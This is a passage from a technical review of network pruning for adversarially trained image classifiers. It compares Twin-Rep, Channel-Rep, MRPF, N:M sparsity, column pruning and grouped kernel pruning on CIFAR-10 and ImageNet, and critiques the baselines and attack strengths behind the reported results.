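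They report larger gains over other pruning methods, with robust accuracy up by 10.3 points at 70% sparsity and by 15.5 points above 90%. The abstract omits the attack, the baseline, and whether sparsity counts filters or weights, so these gains can't be compared directly with the others. A weak baseline could explain much of the improvement. Li and colleagues gained about as much over plain magnitude pruning when they removed 70% of a ResNet18's channels.

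### Training each weight as a product

Li and colleagues rank channels simply but change how the weights are trained. Their first method, Twin-Rep, splits each weight into two factors, $\theta = w_1 w_2$, and trains both on the adversarial loss. To prune, it deletes the weights with the smallest products, or the channels whose filters have the smallest norm, and continues training the rest. Finally, it multiplies the factors together, so the finished network has ordinary weights.

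The product form drives many weights towards zero. If the loss has gradient $g$ with respect to $\theta$, the gradient with respect to $w_1$ is $g w_2$ and the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $g w_1$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the weight by about

$$-\eta\, g\, (w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

A gradient step moves a weight of 0.25, stored as 0.5 × 0.5, by $0.5\,\eta g$, but it moves a weight of 0.01, stored as 0.1 × 0.1, by only $0.02\,\eta g$, a twenty-fifth as much. Weight decay shrinks both by the same proportion, so a small weight needs a persistent gradient to avoid shrinking toward zero.

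Decay on the two factors penalizes small weights more heavily than ordinary weight decay on their product, although Li and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. It adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is at least $\lambda |w_1 w_2|$, with equality when the factors have the same size. It therefore acts much like a penalty on the weight's absolute value, a standard way of producing sparse solutions. For the weight of 0.01, $\lambda |w_1 w_2|$ is 200 times the ordinary squared penalty.

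When most weights are already near zero, deleting them does little damage. A VGG16 that Li and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept its robustness after they removed 99% of its weights without fine-tuning. The two factors have to stay separate during training, because multiplying them together beforehand gave about the same result as ordinary weights. Keeping them separate adds almost no computation, but it takes 1.22 times as much memory at a batch size of 128.

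This suits unstructured pruning better than channel pruning, because the small weights are scattered and a channel can be removed only if all the weights in its filter are small. Channel-Rep, the variant for channels, instead writes a layer's weights as a matrix product, $\theta = W_1 W_2$. $W_2$ has the shape of the original weights, and $W_1$ is a square matrix with a row and a column for each output channel.

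Each filter then becomes a mixture of all the filters in $W_2$. If the first row of $W_1$ is (0.8, 0.3), the first filter is 0.8 times one base filter plus 0.3 times another. Deleting the second output channel still leaves part of the second base filter in the first channel. A matrix product of this kind can equal any set of filters, so Channel-Rep changes the path that training takes but can't produce a network that ordinary training couldn't.

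On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 without 70% of its channels, this path raised clean accuracy along with robust accuracy:

| Training form | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 69.7 | 37.1 |
| Twin-Rep | 74.5 | 45.9 |
| Channel-Rep | 77.4 | 47.7 |

Li and colleagues don't name the attack for these figures, though it was probably PGD. The three versions apparently use the same norm to rank channels and prune at the same epoch, so a better ranking rule can't explain the gain of 10.6 points. This is the largest recovery of robust accuracy in these equal-compression comparisons of channel pruning, and it leaves the network less than two points behind the best weight-pruned one of about the same size. That gap is wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where Channel-Rep reaches 15.6% against 20.8%.

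### Whether fine-tuning matters more than the ranking

Bai and colleagues, who drew the conclusion on Tiny-ImageNet that fine-tuning matters more than the ranking rule, make the same case on CIFAR-10. Their method, MRPF, still sets each layer's rate from its sensitivity $s_i$. To measure $s_i$, it changes one layer's weights within a small limit in whichever direction raises the adversarial loss, and it records the rise. Layer $i$ then loses the fraction

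$$p_i = \min\Big(r_g \cdot \frac{1/s_i}{\sum_j 1/s_j},\; r_{max}\Big)$$

of its channels, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The constant $r_g$ sets the overall amount of pruning. With three layers of sensitivity 0.5, 1 and 2 and $r_g = 1.5$, the layers lose 86%, 43% and 21% of their channels, unless the cap $r_{max}$ is lower.

The evidence for their argument comes from experiments that change one component at a time. All the networks below are ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first three rows differ in the rule that ranks channels, and the last three in the adversarial training loss used for fine-tuning.

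| Variant | Operations removed | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by magnitude | 52.6% | 83.6 | 48.8 |
| Rank by Taylor criterion | 52.6% | 83.2 | 48.8 |
| Rank by LAMP | 52.6% | 85.2 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tune with TRADES | 74.5% | 83.2 | 52.0 |
| Fine-tune with MART | 74.5% | 83.4 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tune with PGD training | 74.5% | 85.8 | 30.5 |

Robust accuracy varies by less than one percentage point across ranking rules and by 21 points across fine-tuning losses. On VGG16, it varies by 2 and 14 points, respectively.

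The experiment's setup favours this result, though. The unpruned ResNet18 had only 11.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a good ranking had very little robustness to preserve, and nearly all of the final robustness had to come from fine-tuning. The comparison of ranking rules also removed only about half the operations, which leaves plenty of capacity even with a mediocre choice of channels.

Results at harsher compression suggest the opposite, at least for individual weights. Fine-tuning evidently can't repair every bad mask. HYDRA and HARP both start from an adversarially trained network and fine-tune for 100 epochs, yet their PGD accuracies on VGG16 differ by seven points at 99% sparsity. HYDRA also collapsed when channel pruning halved the operations, despite the same fine-tuning.

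Bai and colleagues also report that MRPF beats the channel-pruned networks in the 2024 benchmark. At a nominal 90% on ResNet18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4%, compared with 44.3% for TwinRep and 41.6% for HARP. They describe the levels as approximate parameter sparsity, but MRPF's actual figure at this level is 84.4%, and elsewhere the paper gives the matching figures for milder levels as reductions in operations. If the 84.4% also counts operations, MRPF's network keeps about 16% of them, while a network that has lost 90% of the channels in every layer keeps about 1%. That difference in size could easily explain MRPF's lead of two to five points.

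## N:M sparsity and other patterns between weights and channels

Even with learned choices, a channel-pruned network usually ends up a few points less robust than a weight-pruned one of the same size. Several patterns remove units larger than a freely chosen single weight but smaller than a channel, including N:M sparsity, column pruning and grouped kernel pruning, which removes small blocks of kernels. All of them keep a layer's full number of output channels. N:M networks have the best-documented clean accuracy, but nobody seems to have published a test of N:M masks in adversarially trained networks. Ye and colleagues tested column pruning with adversarial training, while Zhong and colleagues attacked networks with grouped kernel pruning trained only on clean images.

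### Training an N:M network

NVIDIA's recipe for 2:4 networks is to train a dense network, keep the two largest weights in each group of four, and then repeat the whole training with that mask fixed. PyTorch's *Accelerating Neural Network Training* points out that this takes two training runs and so saves no training time.

Zhou and colleagues need only one run. They keep a dense copy $W$ of all the weights and repeat three steps:

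1. Split the weights into groups of M and set all but the N largest in each group to zero, which gives the sparse weights $\tilde W$.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient $g(\tilde W)$ with the sparse weights.
3. Apply this gradient to the dense copy, including the weights that were zero in step 2.

The third step uses the same straight-through estimator as HARP. A pruned weight keeps changing in the dense copy and returns to the network if it becomes one of the N largest in its group.

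If a 2:4 group has the dense weights 0.3, −0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the network uses only −0.9 and 0.5. If the next update moves the first weight to 0.4 and the last to 0.35, the first replaces the last in the mask, and the update after that may reverse the swap. Zhou and colleagues measured this instability by counting the mask entries that changed between two points in training. They found that the mask changed more under this procedure than under ordinary dense training, and that accuracy was lower. Their explanation is that the gradient for a pruned weight is especially inaccurate, because the network computes it with the weight set to zero but applies it to the weight's non-zero dense value.

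To steady the mask, they shrink the pruned weights a little at every step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \gamma_t\big(g(\tilde W_t) + \lambda_W(\bar{E}_t \odot W_t)\big).$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, and $\bar{E}_t$ has a one for every currently pruned weight and a zero for every other weight. They set $\lambda_W$ to 0.0002. Each step has a tiny effect, but ImageNet training takes over half a million steps. At their learning rates, a weight that stayed pruned throughout and received no other gradient would shrink to less than 1% of its starting size.

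The extra term raised a 2:4 ResNet18's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 69.9% to 71.2%. NVIDIA's recipe reached 70.7% with 200 epochs of training instead of 120. When Zhou and colleagues gave $\lambda_W$ a small negative value, so that pruned weights grew, the mask changed most and accuracy fell to 68.5%.

Later work has mostly refined this procedure. *STEP* (2023), for example, adapts it to Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step using a running estimate of the size of its gradients.

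### Clean accuracy on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet50 with several sparsity patterns and compared it with published networks that use unstructured sparsity. None of these networks was adversarially trained, and all accuracies were measured on unmodified images.

| ResNet50 | Weights left (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 25.6 | 4.09 | 77.3 |
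| 2:4 | 13.8 | 2.15 | 77.0 |
| 4:8 | 13.8 | 2.15 | 77.4 |
| 1:4 | 7.93 | 1.17 | 75.3 |
| 2:8 | 7.93 | 1.17 | 76.2 |
| Unstructured, 80% (STE) | 5.12 | 0.82 | 76.2 |
| Unstructured, 81% (STR) | 5.22 | 0.71 | 76.1 |
| 1:16 | 3.52 | 0.44 | 71.5 |
| Unstructured, 95% (GMP) | 1.28 | 0.20 | 70.6 |

At 50% sparsity, the N:M networks are about as accurate as the dense network. Larger groups improve accuracy at the same sparsity because they allow more masks. For every eight weights, 4:8 allows 70 masks and 2:4 allows 36.

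The networks keep more weights than their patterns imply. A 1:16 pattern applied to all 25.6 million weights would keep 1.6 million, but the 1:16 network keeps 3.52 million, so it is about 86% sparse overall. The counts for every pattern in the table are what we would expect if the last layer, with its 2.05 million weights, stays dense and only the convolutions follow the pattern.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their networks outperform all earlier methods, even the unstructured ones, but they compare networks with different numbers of weights. The 2:8 network has 55% more weights than the unstructured network with the same accuracy, and the 1:16 network has 2.75 times as many as the unstructured network it beats by 0.9 points. At equal weight counts, unstructured sparsity would probably still be more accurate.

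Their comparison with smaller dense networks is more useful here, because a smaller dense network is also what channel pruning produces. RegNetX is a family of efficient networks in many sizes. Zhou and colleagues put 2:4 masks on the larger members, which halved their operations, and the results can be set beside dense members with the same operation count:

| Operations (billions) | Dense RegNetX | Larger RegNetX with 2:4 |
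|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| 0.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| 1.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 |

The sparse network is more accurate in every row, by one to three points. A ResNet50 made 25% wider and pruned to 2:8 also reached 77.5%, against 77.0% for the normal-width 2:4 network, with fewer weights and operations. Both results suggest that, for clean accuracy, keeping a large network and removing weights evenly is better than using a small dense one. They don't directly compare 2:4 masks with channel pruning, because the small RegNetX networks were not made by pruning larger ones.

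A 2:4 mask works better in networks with spare capacity. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points in the smallest RegNetX but by only 0.1 points in one with eight times as many operations. Adversarially trained networks tend to have less spare capacity, so they may behave more like the smallest RegNetX.

### Adding an attack to the training loop

For adversarial training, the loss in each step must include an attack on the sparse network:

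$$\delta_t \approx \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\tilde W_t,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \gamma_t\big(\nabla_{\tilde W} L(\tilde W_t,\, x+\delta_t,\, y) + \lambda_W(\bar{E}_t \odot W_t)\big).$$

The attack has to use the sparse weights $\tilde W_t$ because those are the weights that will be deployed. An attack on the dense copy would find examples that fool a slightly different network. On MNIST, Ye and colleagues found that networks were most vulnerable to adversarial examples generated on themselves, so training against the dense copy would probably make the sparse network less robust.

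The mask depends on the weights and not on the image, so it stays fixed while PGD runs. With ten-step PGD, each training step uses the same mask for eleven forward and eleven backward passes. This could make sparse hardware more useful than in ordinary training. According to PyTorch, the mask can't change once a program has stored the weights in compressed form, so a program that changes the mask at every training step has to compress the weights again each time. In adversarial training, it could reuse the compressed weights for all the passes in that step.

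The backward passes are harder to speed up because the 2:4 pattern lies along the wrong dimension for them. Hubara and colleagues propose transposable masks, which satisfy the N:M rule along both rows and columns. *Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* uses one mask for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. This allows more possible masks than the transposable rule does, but the gradient no longer exactly matches the network in the forward pass. In adversarial training, this mismatch would presumably weaken the attack, because PGD would follow slightly wrong gradients, though the method's published tests concern ordinary training. Anyone using the method would at least need to test the finished network with exact gradients, or it could look more robust than it is.

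Small changes to the pruning methods in the robustness literature would let them produce N:M masks. Ye and colleagues' algorithm needs one more projection rule, which keeps the N entries of $\theta + u$ with the largest absolute values in each group. Because the groups don't overlap, the result is exactly the N:M table closest to $\theta + u$. HYDRA could likewise keep the N highest scores in each group. So technical difficulty doesn't explain why nobody has published the experiment. Aojun Zhou, the first author of the N:M paper, had also co-authored Ye and colleagues' paper two years earlier.

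### What other results imply about robust N:M networks

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test N:M masks, such as 2:4, in adversarially trained networks. Piras and colleagues sort the 26 methods in their 2024 survey only into structured and unstructured pruning, with 13 methods offering structured pruning and 21 offering unstructured. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, from August 2026, uses the same two categories. The closest work is *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), which introduces Flying Bird, a method that removes and restores single weights during adversarial training. In that paper, sparse training reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images and kept accuracy competitive. So a mask that changes during adversarial training can work, at least when no rule sets how many weights to keep in each group.

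Any estimate of an N:M network's robust accuracy is therefore an inference from experiments on other patterns.

At 50% sparsity, the loss in robust accuracy is probably small. When Wang and colleagues removed 60% of ResNet18's individual weights, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by one point under PGD. Channel pruning also loses little in this range. Ye and colleagues halved the filters in every layer, which leaves about a quarter of the weights, and robust accuracy fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. A channel-pruned network with half its weights would be wider and would presumably lose less, so 2:4 sparsity may gain only about a point over channel pruning on this network. This estimate is uncertain, because HARP's ResNet18 lost nearly seven points of AutoAttack accuracy at a 50% channel-pruning rate. With a procedure like that, 2:4 masks might help more.

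A robust network with unstructured sparsity could also be converted to N:M sparsity. Hubara and colleagues did this with a ResNet50, losing less than 1% clean accuracy with little or no retraining. If a network is 90% sparse and its remaining weights are scattered randomly, removing about 1% of them is enough to satisfy the 2:4 rule. HARP's 90% sparse ResNet18 has 45.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a converted version might stay close to that. The best 2:4 network should have a training loss at least as low as the converted network's, because a 2:4 mask may keep up to half of all the weights, so the converted network is itself a 2:4 network.

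Uneven layer-wise rates make the conversion harder. If the kept weights were scattered at random, the conversion would remove about 8% of them in a layer that keeps 30% of its weights, and about 19% in a layer that keeps half. HARP keeps more weights in the first and last layers, so those would lose the largest share. These layers could be left dense, as Zhou and colleagues apparently did with the last layer. The first layer may have to stay dense anyway, since it has only three input channels and a group of four along them doesn't fit.

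The gap between pruning channels and pruning weights matters more at high sparsity, which 2:4 can't reach. A 1:16 mask keeps 6.25% of the weights. Two of Ye and colleagues' networks probably keep the same share. Their smallest unstructured ResNet18 had about 47% robust accuracy under PGD, and their ResNet with a quarter of its filters had 47.2%. A 1:16 network could be compared directly with both. In a layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters, it would keep all the filters with 36 weights each, while the channel-pruned layer would have 16 filters with 144 weights each. On ResNet18, a 1:16 network may gain nothing over channel pruning, since the two figures are level. On VGG16, where the unstructured network led by about four points, it should recover whatever part of that gap comes from narrow layers. It wouldn't run faster than a 2:4 network on current NVIDIA hardware.

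A 1:16 mask also prunes every group at the same rate, and in the robust networks that Zhao and Wressnegger tested, a uniform rate did much worse than a varied one at 99% sparsity. N could vary by layer, keeping 8 of every 16 weights in a small early layer and 1 of every 16 in a late one. Zhou and colleagues suggest mixing such patterns but leave it for future work. Even then, no layer can be pruned beyond 93.75% with groups of 16 unless some groups are removed entirely, and HARP prunes some layers far more heavily than that.

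Clean accuracy doesn't show how much robustness an N:M network loses. At 75% sparsity in the VGG4 experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, the adversarially trained network lost about three times as large a share of its robust accuracy as the ordinary network lost of its clean accuracy. The 1:4 and 2:8 patterns, which are also 75% sparse, lower ResNet50's clean ImageNet accuracy by only one or two points. With adversarial training, the loss in robust accuracy might be several times as large.

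### Column pruning

Column pruning has had a direct test under adversarial training, in which Ye and colleagues' column-pruned networks came between their filter-pruned and unstructured ones.

There are two reasons to expect column pruning to do better than filter pruning. It has many more masks to choose from, since the example layer with 128 filters has 576 columns. It also keeps all 128 output channels, because every filter stays and skips the same input values. When a program writes the convolution as a matrix multiplication with one row per filter, the remaining columns form a smaller dense matrix. The program then needs only one list of positions for the layer instead of an index for each weight, but standard convolution routines are written for full kernels and can't use this layout directly.

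Ye and colleagues' comparison probably favours column pruning, as it does single-weight pruning, because the filter-pruned networks keep fewer weights. At the smallest size, the column-pruned network would keep about 1/16 of its weights and the filter-pruned one about 1/256. They plot the column results without listing the values, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage would remain at equal weight counts.

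### Grouped kernel pruning

Grouped kernel pruning gets closer to the flexibility of weight pruning without needing special hardware. A grouped convolution splits its filters into groups, and each group processes only its own share of the input channels.

Suppose a layer has six input channels and six filters, for a total of 36 kernels, and the filters are divided into three groups of two. Within a group, the two kernels that take the same input channel form a grouped kernel, and pruning removes or keeps both together. The first group might keep the grouped kernels for channels 1, 2 and 4, the second those for 2, 4 and 6, and the third those for 3, 5 and 6. That leaves 18 kernels. The pruned layer arranges its inputs in the order 1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 6, repeating channels 2, 4 and 6, and runs a dense grouped convolution with three inputs and two outputs per group. It still has six output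 channels. This pattern resembles N:M sparsity applied to kernels instead of weights, because every group keeps three of its six grouped kernels.

SR-GKP, a method by Zhong and colleagues, chooses the groups and kernels with robustness in mind. They start from evidence that convolutional networks overfit to fine, high-frequency detail, which an attacker can easily change. When they kept only the high-frequency part of the CIFAR-10 test images, using a middle filter setting, an unpruned ResNet56 classified 50.8% of them correctly, and three channel-pruned versions got between 55.5% and 57.5%. Pruned networks therefore seem to rely on this detail slightly more.

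Earlier research links reliance on fine detail to kernels whose neighbouring weights differ sharply. SR-GKP measures this roughness by summing $|k_j^2 - k_i^2|$ over all pairs of neighbouring weights in a kernel, so a lower total means a smoother kernel. As printed, the formula ignores signs, so a weight of 0.5 next to one of −0.5 counts as perfectly smooth, although that pair responds strongly to fine detail.

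The procedure takes a trained network and needs no images until fine-tuning:

1. Sort the filters by smoothness and deal them out in a snaking order. With three groups, the first three filters go to groups 1, 2 and 3, and the next three to groups 3, 2 and 1. This balances the groups.
2. In each group, start from one grouped kernel and add others step by step. Score each possible set by its rank for distance, which is higher when the kernels differ more from one another, and by its rank for smoothness.
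3. Keep the few best sets after each addition and continue until the group has its target number of kernels.
4. Rewrite the layer as a grouped convolution and fine-tune the network on clean images.

The score in step 2 is $\alpha$ times the distance rank plus $1-\alpha$ times the smoothness rank. With $\alpha = 0.75$, a set with distance rank 3 and smoothness rank 2 scores 2.75, which beats the 2.25 of a set with the ranks reversed. Smoothness is therefore only a secondary criterion. When Zhong and colleagues simply removed the roughest grouped kernels, clean accuracy fell sharply.

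They compared SR-GKP with other structured methods on ResNet56 and CIFAR-10. FPGM and SFP are filter-pruning methods that train only on clean images, and Robust-ADMM is Ye and colleagues' adversarially trained filter pruning. All the pruned networks below have about 0.48 million weights, down from 0.85 million, and about 72 million operations, down from 127 million. For methods with several saved versions, the table shows the one with the best clean accuracy.

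| ResNet56 | Clean | FGSM, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | FGSM, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | Three-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 93.2 | 75.2 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| FPGM | 93.6 | 75.3 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| SFP | 93.2 | 75.6 | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| SR-GKP | 94.1 | 75.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Robust-ADMM | 78.4 | 75.2 | 27.8 | 61.2 |

SR-GKP has the best clean accuracy, but under attack it is nearly tied with FPGM and SFP. Zhong and colleagues also report results for the best saved version under each attack, where SR-GKP scores 44.9% under PGD and FPGM scores 44.7%. SR-GKP is well ahead of some newer methods, including one from 2021 that scored 34.9% under PGD. Averaged over four measures and three ResNets, it ranked first among 13 methods.

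On ImageNet, SR-GKP removed a third of ResNet50's operations. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.3%, and accuracy under three-step PGD at 4/255 fell from 9.3% to 7.9%. FPGM, with slightly fewer operations, reached 75.0% clean accuracy and 7.4% under the same attack.

These attacks are too weak to measure robustness. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where it starts, so the CIFAR-10 attack can't reach its limit of 8/255 unless it begins at a random point. Ye and colleagues' naturally trained ResNet18 scored 0% under ten-step PGD at the same limit, and SR-GKP's 43.9% would probably also fall to nearly zero under that attack. Piras and colleagues list SR-GKP as the only method in their survey that uses natural training both before and after pruning, and as one of three tested with fewer than ten PGD steps.

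The adversarially trained network scored 61.2%, and Zhong and colleagues respond that its defence doesn't seem to generalise to other attacks. Under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$, it scored 27.8%, compared with 42.6% for SR-GKP. But that perturbation limit is about 25/255, three times the one used in its training. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, about 2.6/255, it lost only three points of accuracy, while SR-GKP lost 18. All five networks in the table have nearly the same accuracy under this milder attack, although the adversarially trained one was 15 points lower before the attack.

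Grouped kernel pruning might still help an adversarially trained network, since it keeps all the output channels and allows more freedom in choosing which weights to remove than channel pruning does. SR-GKP works on any trained convolutional network, so one could test this by pruning an adversarially trained ResNet and then fine-tuning it adversarially. A compression of 44% would be too mild to show much, because channel pruning loses little at that level. A more informative test would remove at least 90% of the weights and use AutoAttack to compare the result with a channel-pruned network of the same size.
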